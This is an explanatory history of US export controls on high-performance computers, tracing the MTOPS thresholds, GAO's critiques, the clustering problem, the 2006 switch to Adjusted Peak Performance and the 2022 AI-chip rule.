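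Computers became much faster in that time. In October 1999 the fastest eight-processor machine with Intel chips was rated at 8,983 MTOPS, and manufacturers told GAO they expected one rated at 12,251 by July 2000. By August 2000 the forecast for early 2001 was 26,000. A notification level set to match the eight-processor machines of summer 2000 would be less than half the rating of the machines expected about six months later.

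Congress shortened the wait to 60 days on October 30, 2000, but only for reports the President sent after that date. He had reported the 28,000 notification level in August, so it could not take effect until February 26, 2001. He reported the 85,000 level on January 19, 2001, and it replaced the 28,000 level on March 20, after only 22 days.

The wait was meant to give Congress time to review the President's reasons before the change took effect. The shorter period left little time for this. When the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs heard GAO's assessment of the 85,000 level on March 15, 2001, the notification change was due to take effect five days later.

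### The Power Mac G4

The first of these delays affected Apple's Power Mac G4, a desktop computer. Apple released it on August 31, 1999, according to the technology site TechJunkie. In October, Asiaweek's *iMac, G3, But No G4?* (1999) reported that the US government had kept the machine out of China, Vietnam, Pakistan, the Middle East and much of the former Soviet bloc. The magazine said this was because the G4 could do more than a billion calculations a second, which made it a supercomputer under American export rules.

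The rules used MTOPS, however, and the relevant limit was 2,000. Ratings that GAO collected from chip manufacturers that October put the 400-megahertz G4 at 2,469 MTOPS. TechJunkie's later account gives 2,775 for the 450-megahertz version, which is consistent with the GAO figure, since scaling that figure by clock speed gives 2,778. TechJunkie wrongly says that the July 1999 decision raised the limit from 2,000 to 28,000; the new limit was 6,500.

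The G4 was above the notification level but far below the civilian license level, which had risen to 12,300 four weeks before the G4's release. A university in Beijing could therefore buy one without a license if no agency objected. But Apple would have had to file a notice for each sale, wait ten days and report the delivery, and Commerce would have had to check the machine afterward. This procedure was meant for computers sold a few at a time, and it may have been almost as discouraging as a license requirement for a desktop sold through dealers.

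President Clinton had already sent Congress the required report in July, and the increase in the notification level needed no vote. Asiaweek nevertheless reported that there was no quick solution, and that Apple would have to lobby Clinton, who would then have to make a case to the Senate. The notification level rose to 6,500 MTOPS on January 23, 2000, which put the G4 below it. If it had risen in August with the civilian license level, the G4 would have been under both before it went on sale.

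Apple was not alone in this. AMD's 700-megahertz Athlon, a chip for ordinary personal computers, rated 2,130 MTOPS.

### The PlayStation 2

In a separate case in 2000, Japan also put a consumer product, Sony's PlayStation 2, under export rules for military technology. The Los Angeles Times' *Sony’s High-Tech Playstation2 Will Require Military Export License* reported that Japan's Trade Ministry would require special permits to export the console. The newspaper Asahi had compared parts of the machine to a small supercomputer because they processed high-quality images quickly, as missile guidance systems do. According to Hong (2000), in *Loosened Controls*, the first restrictions came in early March because of the console's encryption technology, and the concern about weapons followed in April.

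The reported grounds were therefore image processing and encryption, not an MTOPS rating. A later Make Tech Easier account explains that exporters needed approval for shipments of certain controlled products worth more than 50,000 yen. A PlayStation 2 cost 39,800 yen, so one console fell below the limit and two exceeded it.

Sony officials described the restrictions as little more than extra paperwork, Widescreen Review reported. The ministry eased the restrictions within days of the first news stories. In Widescreen Review's *Japan Eases Export Limits On Sony PlayStation2* (2000), the trade minister called the console "a general-purpose product" and said his ministry had simplified the procedures. By then Sony had shipped 1.4 million consoles in Japan in a month.

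Japanese officials could fix their problem by changing a procedure. Their American counterparts had to report to Congress and wait six months.

### The increases of 1999 and 2000

The July 1999 figures came almost directly from Intel's product plans. Defense and Commerce officials told GAO that they had chosen 12,300 MTOPS because of an eight-processor computer with an Intel chip that they expected in mid-2000. Intel estimated that such a machine would reach 12,251 MTOPS. The 6,500 level for military buyers was likewise just above the 6,250 expected of a four-processor version. In its rule, the Bureau of Export Administration called computers up to 6,500 MTOPS uncontrollable because they were widely available commercially.

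GAO objected that nobody had defined "widely available" or "uncontrollable". The case was weaker for eight-processor machines than for four-processor ones, because companies had only begun selling eight-processor machines with Intel's Pentium chips that summer. Three of the largest sellers also told GAO that a customer who wanted to add a processor had to go back to the manufacturer to have the chip modified. This undercut the claim that buyers could upgrade the machines themselves.

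The Defense Department replied that manufacturers would produce these systems in the millions. An industry study that the agencies themselves had used put sales in 2000 at fewer than 200,000 eight-processor systems and about 550,000 four-processor ones. GAO was right that Defense had exaggerated, but even the lower forecast is far above the range where, according to what companies had told the Stanford researchers, tracking becomes difficult. GAO's stronger argument was that most of the sales would be in the United States and allied countries, where the authorities had some control over what happened to the systems after sale.

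It recommended that Commerce define the two terms. Commerce answered that the terms required judgment and that it would look into whether defining them would be useful.

The March 2000 notice in the Federal Register (2000) gave the same kind of explanation for the second increase, to 20,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers and 12,500 for military ones. It cited continuing progress in the computer industry and called 12,500 a "realistic and enforceable" notification level, given what was commercially available.

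For the August 2000 increase, the administration again relied on companies' predictions of what they would sell in the next six months. GAO's *System for Controlling Exports of High Performance Computing Is Ineffective* (2000) sets out the figures:

- The fastest mass-market processor on sale in August rated between 3,000 and 4,000 MTOPS.
- A new one of 6,100 MTOPS was due in the fall, and a computer with four of them would rate about 24,000.
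- A computer with eight processors and a rating of 26,000 would be widely available in early 2001.

Officials set the level at 28,000, about 8 percent above the eight-processor machine.

The new level left room for the products due in the next few months but little beyond them, a smaller margin than it appears. The eight-processor machine's 26,000 MTOPS equals 3,250 per processor, so it must have used a slower chip than the four-processor one. Once a manufacturer built an eight-processor computer with the new chip, it would be rated at about 48,000 MTOPS. Setting the level this way was reasonable with a review every six months, but it meant officials were already committed to another increase if the new chip sold well.

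The same rule ended the distinction between civilian and military buyers. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000) explained that the two levels had reflected a difference between four-processor and eight-processor computers, the latter having been harder to obtain and assemble. Better chips, circuit boards and operating systems had since removed that difference. On this account, the lower level for military buyers had come to reflect the power of a machine that the government thought anyone could get, rather than a judgment about the buyer.

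### The jump to 85,000

In January 2001, ten days before leaving office, President Clinton announced a threefold increase to 85,000 MTOPS. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Implementation of Presidential Announcement of January 10, 2001* (2001) justified the increase by the widespread availability of computers, including the performance users could achieve by clustering personal computers. A few weeks earlier, GAO had faulted the administration for leaving clusters out of its calculations, although people had already built clusters that reached about 70,000 MTOPS. The new threshold was above that figure, and the criticism seems likely to have had some influence, though GAO had asked for a fuller study of the controls, not a higher threshold.

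The increase also left the notice procedure with no computers to cover. From March 20, 2001, the notification and license levels were equal, so exporters needed a license for computers above that level and had nothing to report for those below it.

Senator Fred Thompson, who chaired the March 2001 hearing, objected to this in particular. In the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' *High Performance Computer Export Controls* (2001), he said that a record of sales was worth having even where no license was needed, and that without a proper assessment the country was "flying blind". He also said the threshold had risen from 2,000 to 85,000 MTOPS within a year. Those figures are correct for military buyers and for notices, but the threshold for civilian buyers, who accounted for most sales, rose about sevenfold, from 12,300 MTOPS at the start of 2000.

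Senator Robert Bennett thought controls would mostly hurt American companies. He said manufacturers in France, Germany, Japan and China were making chips as powerful as some that the United States had tried to control. He argued that if American companies could not sell to China, Chinese companies would develop their own chips and later compete with American companies elsewhere.

### The Itanium forecast

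The next increase began in August 2001, when the Computer Coalition for Responsible Exports, an alliance of American computer companies and trade associations, wrote to the Commerce Department to ask for a higher threshold. In a report to Congress dated December 28, 2001, the Bush administration predicted that servers (computers that manage a network's traffic and data) with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors would be widely available in early 2002. Such a server rated close to 190,000 MTOPS. Five days later the President announced 190,000 MTOPS as the new threshold. It took effect on March 3, 2002, according to the Bureau of Export Administration (2002).

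The administration had named ten companies that would make these servers: Bull, Compaq, Dell, Fujitsu-Siemens, Hitachi, Hewlett Packard, IBM, Mitsubishi, NEC and Unisys. GAO contacted all ten for its 2002 report and found that only Unisys was producing one as of May 2002. The others said they would not introduce such a server that year or had no plans to make one, because there was little software or demand for it. A market research firm found that nobody had shipped a 32-processor Itanium server in the first quarter.

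Officials correctly predicted the machine's power but misjudged how many companies would sell it. The 1999 and 2000 forecasts had concerned computers with four or eight processors, from product lines that were already selling. The Itanium forecast assumed that a new kind of processor would succeed and that customers would want 32 of them in one machine. Officials could not predict either from the usual growth of chip speeds.

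Officials had not independently checked industry's claims. Defense officials told GAO that industry representatives had said the new servers would flood the market, that China was the important long-term market, and that foreign competitors would capture it if the threshold stayed where it was. Export regulations provided for a formal study of whether foreign companies could supply a controlled product. Commerce officials said they had not done one because industry had made its case informally, and senior officials said the department lacked the resources. Commerce had looked at manufacturers' websites, met with other agencies and talked to companies. GAO found little in Commerce's files on the availability of these servers beyond the coalition's letter.

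Commerce was less accommodating to makers of semiconductor equipment. GAO noted that they had given the department proof that foreign competitors were selling to restricted destinations, but that it had not accepted their case.

### Why the forecasts came from industry

It made sense to ask the companies, because a forecast for the next six months depends on products that have not yet come out, and manufacturers know their own plans best. The agencies also had limited staff for this work. The Commerce Department's *2002 Report on Foreign Policy Export Controls* (2002) cites private-sector forecasts that computers above the current thresholds might soon be available from foreign manufacturers.

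But the companies had an interest in a high forecast. A forecast that is too low may force a company to apply for licenses or lose customers, while one that is too high leads the government to set the threshold too high, which loses the company no sales. A manufacturer that is unsure how well a product will sell therefore has good reason to give the government its optimistic estimate. One of the coalition's two chairmen was the director of government affairs at Unisys, the only one of the ten companies making the machine. Unisys may well have believed that its competitors would follow.

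The sales at stake were small at the time. In 2001, Commerce received 16 license applications for computers at or above 85,000 MTOPS and approved 15, including six for China. Senator Thompson had concluded that the industry's real concern was future sales, and the emphasis on China as a long-term market supports his conclusion.

### Military uses

The President had to report on three subjects, one of which was the availability of computers. GAO made much the same criticism about the other two each time.

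In a July 1999 report, the administration stated that the military used computers of every power, so computers at every performance level had significant military uses. This is probably true, but it meant that a list of military uses could not affect the choice of threshold. The report then discussed the economic importance of the computer industry instead of the effect on national security.

In August 2000 the administration mentioned 22 military uses. In the 1998 study by Goodman, Wolcott and Homer, GAO counted 172 that were running on computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS. Defense officials had taken their information from the same study but reported on only three of its ten categories. They said they lacked the resources to do their own review.

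The figure of 172 overstates the effect of the increase, because it includes every use on a computer below 28,000 MTOPS, and civilian buyers could already get machines of up to 20,000 MTOPS without a license. Of these uses, 47 were on computers between the two levels. As in the 1995 study, some of those 47 may also have needed less power than the computers they ran on. The omission still clearly failed to meet the law's requirement, since Congress had asked for all potential uses, and copying a longer list would have taken little effort.

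The December 2001 report gave even less detail. It stated that powerful computers would be of little or no value to countries that did not know how to use them for military purposes. GAO pointed out that this left out China and Russia, which had that knowledge. In April 2001 the Energy Department's nuclear weapons agency had concluded that computers with an effective performance of 10,000 MTOPS or more would be of significant use to China's weapons designers. The new threshold was nineteen times that figure, though it was a theoretical rating, which is usually higher than effective performance.

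Defense officials told GAO that the market, and what the administration believed it could control, had determined the 190,000 level. Military uses had not.

### The agencies' replies

In 2000, Commerce and Defense generally accepted GAO's findings but rejected its proposal for a panel of experts, saying the government was already studying the question. GAO asked for documents on this work and received none. The Energy Department supported the panel.

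Their replies to GAO's 2002 report differed more. Commerce disagreed with the report outright and said the administration had conducted a thorough review. It conceded that the market for Itanium servers "may not have materialized as quickly as anticipated", but argued that controls had to take account of the computing power available through clusters. It also denied that the coalition's letter was the only reason for the change, saying that most members of the Wassenaar Arrangement wanted to stop controlling computers altogether. GAO answered that officials at both Commerce and Defense had confirmed the letter's role.

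Commerce and GAO also disagreed about whether the United States had acted alone. Commerce said that only the license exception had gone up, while the control list level still matched Wassenaar's. GAO thought this made no practical difference. Some Wassenaar members had no such exceptions, so their companies needed licenses where American companies did not, and other members had complained. The text of the regulations supported Commerce's position, but GAO described the effect on exporters more accurately.

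Defense did not respond to the findings. It wrote that it was reviewing computer controls and looking at other ways to measure performance. Its officials had told GAO that the study had no deadline.

The State Department gave the most persuasive defense. It accepted that the analysis had gaps, but not that they undermined the conclusion. It argued that most weapons design could be done on uncontrolled computers, if a little more slowly, and that two American nuclear weapons laboratories were moving to clusters. GAO had pointed out that computers at or below 190,000 MTOPS met 98 percent of the Defense Department's needs, and argued that the administration should therefore have studied the risk before releasing them. State concluded from the same figure that a threshold above nearly every military use could not protect much.

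State's argument explains why officials might have given up on a threshold, but not why they chose 190,000, which came from the Itanium forecast. If clusters had already made powerful computers uncontrollable, sales of 32-processor servers were irrelevant. The administration could have made that case to Congress but had not, perhaps because its own experts disagreed. An October 2001 Defense Department analysis had concluded that clusters did not match the performance of single large machines and did not justify releasing all such machines from export controls.

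## Clustering and the replacement of MTOPS in 2006

By 2000, critics of the MTOPS limits complained that buyers could get around a limit on single machines by linking uncontrolled ones, and also that MTOPS gave misleading ratings even for a single machine. In 2006 the government replaced MTOPS with Adjusted Peak Performance (APP). The new measure rated supercomputers more sensibly but left most clusters uncontrolled.

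### Linking uncontrolled machines

Exporters rated each computer as shipped, and nothing the buyer did afterward changed the rating. Twenty personal computers with 3,500-MTOPS chips, among the fastest on the mass market in August 2000, had a nominal total of 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the 28,000 limit the President had just announced. An ordinary buyer in China could have imported all twenty without a license.

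People were already building clusters of this power. GAO's December 2000 report cited a May 1999 finding that clusters of readily available parts reached about 70,000 MTOPS. The finding came from the Information Systems Technical Advisory Committee, a panel of industry and government experts that advises the Commerce Department. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, confirmed it in February 2000. The Stanford researchers had left clusters out of their 1995 forecast because the links between computers were too slow, but Livermore found that building an effective cluster had become far easier over the previous three years. Clustering added only 10 to 30 percent to the cost of the computers, the necessary software was widely available, and universities around the world taught the programming. These clusters performed up to about a third as well as the best purpose-built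 parallel machines.

Officials at Los Alamos, another weapons laboratory, told GAO that people in China and India had the expertise to build clusters. One Indian computing center advertised a design that joined workstations with commercially available links. The center was on the Commerce Department's Entity List of foreign buyers that raise weapons concerns, so American exporters needed a license to sell to it.

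It is less clear how far clusters exceeded the limit. GAO warned that multiplying one machine's MTOPS rating by the number of machines gives a misleading total, because the machines spend time distributing tasks and exchanging results. If the estimate of "a third" compares systems with equal ratings, a 70,000-MTOPS cluster performed like a purpose-built machine rated at about 23,000. That was more than three times the 7,000 limit on civilian sales when the committee reported in May 1999, but below the 28,000 limit of late 2000. Builders could still add computers, and the next generation of chips would make each one faster.

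### Work that clusters do badly

A cluster works well on a problem that divides into parts that separate computers can work on for a while without results from one another. Members of the advisory committee and a Defense Department official told GAO that some problems do not divide this way, and that clusters might also be impractical on the battlefield, where an answer has to come quickly. If such problems mattered militarily, a limit on single machines could still be useful.

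The traditional supercomputers best suited to this work had specialized processors and very fast connections to memory. Cray, NEC and Fujitsu made them, and industry experts estimated the whole market at about 300 machines a year. That number is near the bottom of the range in which companies said in 1995 that tracking becomes difficult. The case for controlling these machines was therefore much stronger than the case for controlling servers. Its weakness was that officials had not said publicly which military problems required such supercomputers. The President's August 2000 report to Congress mentioned a small number of these problems without identifying any.

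Clusters were also harder to run than to build. Operators had to schedule hundreds of separate jobs and move data between the computers, their disks and archival storage. Computer makers sold software that did this for their own machines, but the owner of a homemade cluster had to do much of it by hand. Livermore thought this would matter less in China and India, where skilled labor was plentiful and cheap. GAO gave the problem more weight in its 2002 report, calling homemade clusters less reliable and arguing that the higher thresholds meant countries of concern did not have to depend on them.

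The State Department's argument that clusters had made computers uncontrollable was thus right for many problems and probably wrong for some. This mixed result suggested a narrower policy of releasing ordinary machines while still controlling specialized ones. MTOPS was poorly suited to that policy because it did not distinguish well between the two kinds of machine.

### What MTOPS got wrong about a single machine

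A processor can complete its maximum number of operations only if data reaches it fast enough. MTOPS ratings depended mostly on the processor's clock rate and did not account for how long it waited for data from memory or the speed of the connections inside the computer. Two machines with the same rating could therefore perform quite differently.

In December 1997, government officials, industry representatives and academics discussed the problem at a meeting sponsored by the Defense Department. GAO reports that they found a computer's actual performance could differ from its MTOPS rating by up to a factor of 2. They still considered MTOPS adequate for a single processor and thought that modest changes could improve it for machines with several processors. They recommended reviewing any performance measure every two years. By 2000, experts in government and industry were telling GAO that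 MTOPS was no longer valid.

A factor-of-2 error in a machine's rating mattered less for the overall level of control than for fairness between products. The civilian limit quadrupled between August 1999 and October 2000, so an error of that size was equivalent to several months of threshold increases. But a manufacturer whose machine was rated just above a limit could lose a sale to a competitor whose machine did the same work and was rated just below it.

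The MTOPS formula also made the machines that officials most wanted to control look weaker relative to the ones they were ready to release. Ordinary chips had acquired circuits for sound and video that work on short numbers, and exporters had to include those operations in the rating. The Federal Register notice of the 2006 rule estimated that this overstated the scientific computing power of machines with these chips by as much as a factor of 2. The formula arguably understated the power of traditional supercomputers as well.

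### The substitutes

GAO collected twelve ideas for fixing the system in 2000. The advisory committee had studied three of them, and nobody had fully assessed whether any would work.

Counting processors was the simplest option. The government might require a license for a computer with eight or more processors. Exporters would not have to calculate MTOPS ratings, and officials would not need to change the rule each time chips improved. Committee members objected that a count was no more accurate than MTOPS. The industry had no agreed definition of a processor, and unusually powerful single processors would need exceptions. A fixed count would also have let computers below the limit be exported without a license as their chips improved, whether or not officials thought it safe.

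The committee rejected power dissipation after a brief study. Japan used this measure to assess computers' environmental effects. It compared watts per MTOPS with the size of the computer's case. Two computers with the same performance could get different results because of their cases, power supplies or disk drives.

The third candidate was Linpack, a standard test program that measures how quickly a computer solves a large set of equations. Such a test shows what a machine actually does, but the result changes with the operating system, and an exporter may not know which one the customer will use. The committee recommended further study, mainly for machines above 100,000 MTOPS. Some industry representatives doubted that companies would ever agree on a benchmark. They also warned that computer designers could work around the purpose of any benchmark the government chose.

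That warning applies to formulas as well as test programs. Once a government publishes how it will rate products, a manufacturer can look for changes that lower a product's rating more than they lower its value to customers.

The other ideas came from outside the committee. The director of the Defense Department's program for modernizing its high-performance computers described a measure of memory bandwidth, possibly combined with the number of processors. This came closest to what the argument about indivisible problems required, because fast access to memory set traditional supercomputers apart. The department was still reviewing the idea and gave GAO no details. According to the later Federal Register notice, the government did not adopt measures of this kind because they raised problems of definition or required even more confidential data from manufacturers than MTOPS did.

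Officials and industry representatives told GAO that the switches and interface cards needed for clustering were already cheap and available worldwide, and that many countries could make them. This made it hard to limit clustering by controlling networking hardware, which would have been the most direct approach. Industry representatives thought only some high-end products could be controlled, because these were proprietary and customers depended on the manufacturer for support. Controls on software had a similar problem, since anyone could download the Linux operating system for free, and governments and companies already guarded the most sensitive programs.

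Other proposals would have tied the threshold to sales or to a ranking of the world's fastest computers, or raised it to whatever level clusters could reach, but none would have stopped anyone from building a cluster.

### Adjusted Peak Performance

Commerce convened a panel of experts in 2004, four years after GAO recommended one. The Defense and Energy Departments also reviewed their own computing needs that year and ran benchmark tests. They concluded that the government could still control expensive proprietary systems and needed a formula to identify them. The Information Systems Technical Advisory Committee developed one. The United States and Japan proposed it to the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose members accepted it in December 2005. BIS put it into force on April 24, 2006.

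The Bureau of Industry and Security's *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006) sets out the calculation. For each processor, the exporter finds the number of floating-point additions and multiplications it completes per clock cycle (FPO), counting only those on numbers of 64 bits or more. Multiplying this by the clock frequency (F) gives the processor's rate (R):

R = FPO × F

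The exporter multiplies each rate by a weight (W) and adds the results:

APP = W₁ × R₁ + W₂ × R₂ + … + Wₙ × Rₙ

W is 0.9 for a vector processor and 0.3 for any other. A vector processor, the kind used in traditional supercomputers, has instructions that perform the same calculation on a whole row of numbers. When R is in teraflops (trillions of operations per second), the result is in weighted teraflops (WT).

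The weights reflect how much of their theoretical speed the two kinds of machine achieved in practice. BIS chose 0.9 after looking at benchmarks and the performance of vector supercomputers on some important applications. It described 0.3 as a rough approximation because other machines varied widely in efficiency.

The guide's examples include the Cray XT3, a supercomputer built from AMD Opteron chips. Each processor runs at 2.6 gigahertz and completes two 64-bit operations per cycle, which gives 0.0052 teraflops. The weight of 0.3 reduces this to 0.00156 WT. An XT3 with 1,024 processors rates 1.597 WT, about twice the first APP threshold of 0.75 WT. It takes 481 of these processors to exceed the threshold, but only 47 of the vector processors in Cray's X1E, which rate 0.0163 WT each.

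A buyer could instead link the same Opterons by Ethernet, an ordinary office network. A cluster of 256 servers with four Opterons each has as many processors as that XT3, but its rating is only 0.00624 WT because the exporter counts only one server. BIS told exporters to add servers together only when special hardware connects them, and Ethernet, InfiniBand and other standard networks did not qualify. This was also the practice under MTOPS, but in 2006 the government kept it knowing how powerful clusters had become.

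APP also did not measure memory speed. It was still a theoretical peak, which BIS described as an upper limit that ignored memory. The formula used the two weights instead of a measurement, so a computer maker could improve or worsen a machine's memory system without changing its APP. But exporters could usually calculate APP from published specifications, whereas under MTOPS even experts with access to confidential design details had sometimes disagreed about a computer's rating.

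In July 2002 Commerce told GAO that replacing MTOPS required a change in the statute, which refers to "composite theoretical performance". In 2006 the administration changed the formula by regulation instead, after sending Congress the same kind of report it sent for an ordinary increase in the threshold. The statute still used the old term in 2023.

### The first threshold

BIS's 2006 rule set the threshold at 0.75 WT, equivalent to 2.5 teraflops for a machine without vector processors. According to the Federal Register, officials considered benchmark results, what the Defense and Energy Departments bought and used, what the government could control, and what tier 3 countries could achieve on their own. They paid particular attention to Chinese clusters on the Top500 list, an academic ranking of the world's fastest computers. Those clusters can have supported a threshold this high only if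 officials added up the performance of all their processors, a calculation exporters did not have to make for clusters on standard networks.

The new threshold was much higher than the old one, though the change of unit obscured this. The government had based the old threshold of 190,000 MTOPS on a server with 32 Itanium processors. By the method in BIS's guide, 32 of the later Itanium 2 chips rated 0.061 WT, about a twelfth of the new threshold. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) found that Commerce had licensed 29 computers for export under extensive conditions since the 2002 increase. Under the new threshold, all but one could go to countries such as China, India and Russia without a license.

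GAO could not determine why officials had chosen 0.75 over other levels, because the officials had not recorded how they reached it. GAO also questioned their reliance on the Top500 list, which draws on information that owners and manufacturers submit. Commerce and Defense replied that they had compared the list with Defense test results and found the two consistent, but they gave GAO no record of how many computers they had compared or whether any were in countries of concern. GAO also criticized the lack of a full assessment of military uses. Defense said such an assessment would be impractical.

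The agencies documented the decision poorly, but it had a sounder basis than the 2002 increase. They relied mainly on computers that already existed, whereas the earlier increase depended on servers that only one of the ten named companies was producing by May 2002.

Wassenaar members set a separate threshold of 0.04 WT for the software and technology needed to develop and produce computers, based on chipmakers' projections of what they would be producing by the end of 2007. The Federal Register gives the example of a dual-core Itanium chip running at 4 gigahertz, which it rates at 0.0384 WT. BIS's guide counts four operations per cycle for the Itanium 2, and at that rate it would take four such chips to reach 0.0384 WT. In December 2006, the fastest Itanium 2 in the guide ran at 1.6 gigahertz.

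BIS converted some minor limits by finding a chip whose MTOPS rating was near the old limit, calculating the chip's APP and rounding up. The old limit of 6 MTOPS for countries under antiterrorism controls, roughly the performance of Intel's 386 chip from the 1980s, became 0.00001 WT.

The main threshold left ordinary products far more room for growth than the thresholds of the late 1990s had. The four-processor Opteron server was rated at less than a hundredth of the 0.75 WT limit, so its successors' performance would have to double almost seven times to reach it. If performance doubled every two years, that would take nearly fourteen years. A desktop computer was unlikely to face export restrictions like those the Power Mac G4 had faced in 1999.

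### From 0.75 to 70 weighted teraflops

Wassenaar members kept raising the threshold, and the United States followed, sometimes slowly. Members agreed on an increase in December 2009, but the President did not send Congress the required report until February 2011, according to *Export Controls for High Performance Computers*, a copy of the rule from the trade-compliance company Visual Compliance. The Federal Register's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2011 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2012) put the next increase into American rules in July 2012. Members agreed on another in 2013, according to Visual Compliance's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation*. They agreed on a further increase in December 2015, which the United States adopted in September 2016 through the Federal Register's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2016).

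On March 14, 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions* (2023) raised the threshold from 29 to 70 WT. The reason was again large servers, this time those with 32 processor sockets, which were already approaching 29 WT and would probably exceed it with the newest chips. Banks, hospitals and other businesses also wanted more powerful database machines. Wassenaar members expected 70 WT to leave enough room for "a few years' growth". BIS expected no change in the number of license applications.

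The margin may have been smaller than that. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of 2022 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions* (October 2023) cited a widely held expectation that a single processor would reach up to 2 WT within a year and up to 2.5 WT by about 2025. Thirty-two such processors would rate up to 64 WT in 2024, just below the threshold, and up to 80 WT by about 2025.

BIS used this forecast to raise a different limit, the one on software and technology, from 15 to 24 WT. New processors had built-in connections that let a company join up to eight of them without special knowledge. Eight processors at 2 WT each total 16 WT, which is above the old limit, and eight at 2.5 WT each total 20 WT, which is below the new one. The Hong Kong Trade and Industry Department's control list, amended in 2025, also uses 24 WT for software.

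From 2006 to 2023 the main threshold rose 93-fold, doubling every 2.6 years on average. Between 1999 and 2002 the civilian limit had doubled almost five times in less than three years. The slower pace caused little trouble because the first APP threshold was far above the performance of ordinary products.

### Why APP missed AI chips

Scientific simulations often need 64-bit numbers because small rounding errors can build up over millions of steps. Training an AI model usually does not require such precision, so designers of AI chips devote much of the silicon to operations on 16-bit or shorter numbers, which take less space and power. APP does not count these operations. The Bureau of Industry and Security told exporters that a computer unable to do 64-bit floating-point arithmetic has an APP of zero.

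A hypothetical chip that performs 300 trillion 16-bit operations a second and has no 64-bit circuits would have a Total Processing Performance of 300 × 16 = 4,800, the threshold that BIS adopted for AI chips in October 2022. Its APP would be zero, so no APP threshold could have covered it. A chip with some 64-bit circuits would have an APP based only on its 64-bit operations. A chip without vector processors needed to perform about 97 trillion of these a second to exceed 29 WT by itself.

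Companies train large AI models on thousands of chips, and many of their data centers connect servers with InfiniBand or Ethernet. Under the 2006 guidance, exporters did not add together the performance of servers connected this way, so even a very large AI cluster would have the Adjusted Peak Performance (APP) of a single server.

The MTOPS formula counted 16-bit floating-point operations at half weight, so it would have rated the hypothetical chip at 150 million MTOPS, nearly 800 times the 2002 threshold of 190,000. But that threshold, if kept, would probably have covered ordinary personal computers by 2022. Officials in 2006 also had good reason to exclude short-number operations, which later became central to AI but at the time inflated the ratings of ordinary computers and added little to the scientific work officials were trying to control.

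In its October 2022 rule, BIS created separate control list entries for advanced chips and the computers that contain them (Federal Register, 2023), rather than adapting APP to the new purpose. The metric stayed in force for other computers, and five months later BIS more than doubled the APP threshold.

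## The October 2022 rule and the chips built to pass it

On October 7, 2022, BIS released its first export threshold for AI chips. It took effect two weeks later and applied mainly to China. The government had raised the MTOPS limits whenever ordinary computers caught up with them, but officials intended to keep this one fixed as American chips got faster. A month after the rule came out, Nvidia confirmed that it was offering Chinese customers a chip that fell just below the threshold.

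### A limit that would not follow the market

Three weeks before the rule, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022) that the United States had used a "sliding scale", under which it needed to stay only a couple of generations ahead of its competitors in certain key technologies. He said it now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips.

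Sullivan did not mention a performance threshold. Thea Kendler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export administration, repeated his point in her *Written Presentation of Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman Kendler* (2022) and told exporters that the new rule sought to put it into practice. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington, wrote in *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* that the administration intended to hold the chip benchmarks constant, so that the gap would grow as the rest of the world advanced.

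The rule itself does not promise to keep the threshold fixed. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) asked the public whether a broader or different control was warranted. A year later, the bureau told commenters that it would keep reviewing the rule and might need to reevaluate its technical parameters over time. Keeping the threshold fixed was therefore a policy that officials could change at any time, and Allen's account is the clearest evidence that they had adopted it.

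Sullivan's "sliding scale" also describes the 1990s computer limits only loosely, because officials never settled how far behind they wanted China to be. A growing gap, which had been a side effect of slow revision in the 1990s, became the goal in 2022.

The new rule also stopped distinguishing between civilian and military buyers in China. BIS cited China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which aims to remove the barriers between commercial and military research. As an example of why the older approach had disappointed officials, Allen cited the 2015 decision to block Intel from selling its high-end Xeon processors to Chinese military supercomputer centers, including the National University of Defense Technology. The university kept building leading supercomputers with the latest Xeons, which it obtained through shell companies. Under the 2022 rule, an exporter needed a license to send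 a controlled chip to anyone in China, and BIS reviewed most applications under a presumption of denial.

### What officials still had to forecast

With a fixed threshold, officials do not need the six-month sales forecasts of the MTOPS years. They do not have to predict how fast Nvidia's next chip will be, because a faster chip only adds to the American lead. The H100, the best American chip in 2022, rated about 15,800, which is 3.3 times a threshold of 4,800. If American chips then double in performance every two years, the best one will rate 13 times the threshold after four years without anyone revising the rule.

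But a fixed threshold depends on other forecasts, which have to stay accurate for longer. One is whether ordinary goods such as game consoles and laptops will eventually reach the AI limit, as office computers reached the MTOPS limits.

Responding to comments in 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security said it had aimed the 2022 controls at "key gateway items" that Chinese companies needed and that China did not make. To limit supply from outside the United States, the Bureau claimed authority over chips made abroad with American software or equipment, under what export lawyers call a foreign direct product rule. It also restricted the equipment that Chinese factories needed to make advanced chips. At the time, China seemed a long way behind in manufacturing. CSIS noted that SMIC, China's most advanced maker of logic chips, had reached mass production of 14-nanometer chips only that year,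 eight years after Intel.

Officials in the 1990s had no comparable way to stop foreign companies from making the machines. This is the best reason to think a fixed threshold could last longer in 2022 than it would have in 1996.

Officials also had to anticipate how chip designers would respond to the rule. That forecast failed first.

### Two conditions joined by "and"

The new entry on the Commerce Control List, 3A090, covered a chip only if it met both of these conditions:

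- Its operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of those operations, came to 4,800 or more.
- It could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more, counting both directions and all of its inputs and outputs. Links to volatile memory, the working memory that a chip loses when the power goes off, did not count.

A companion entry, 4A090, covered computers and circuit boards containing such a chip.

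Both thresholds are at or just below the specifications of Nvidia's A100, a data center chip from 2020, so BIS seems to have based the limit on an existing product. Kendler said the measures applied only to the most advanced chips and supercomputers "that exist today".

According to CSIS, the White House used the second condition, interconnect speed, to confine the controls to chips that customers would network together in data centers. Companies train large AI models on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, so these chips have fast links. A game console chip can also do a great deal of arithmetic, but it works mostly alone. If the rule had limited only arithmetic, it might have covered a future console or desktop computer, as earlier controls restricted the Power Mac G4 in 1999.

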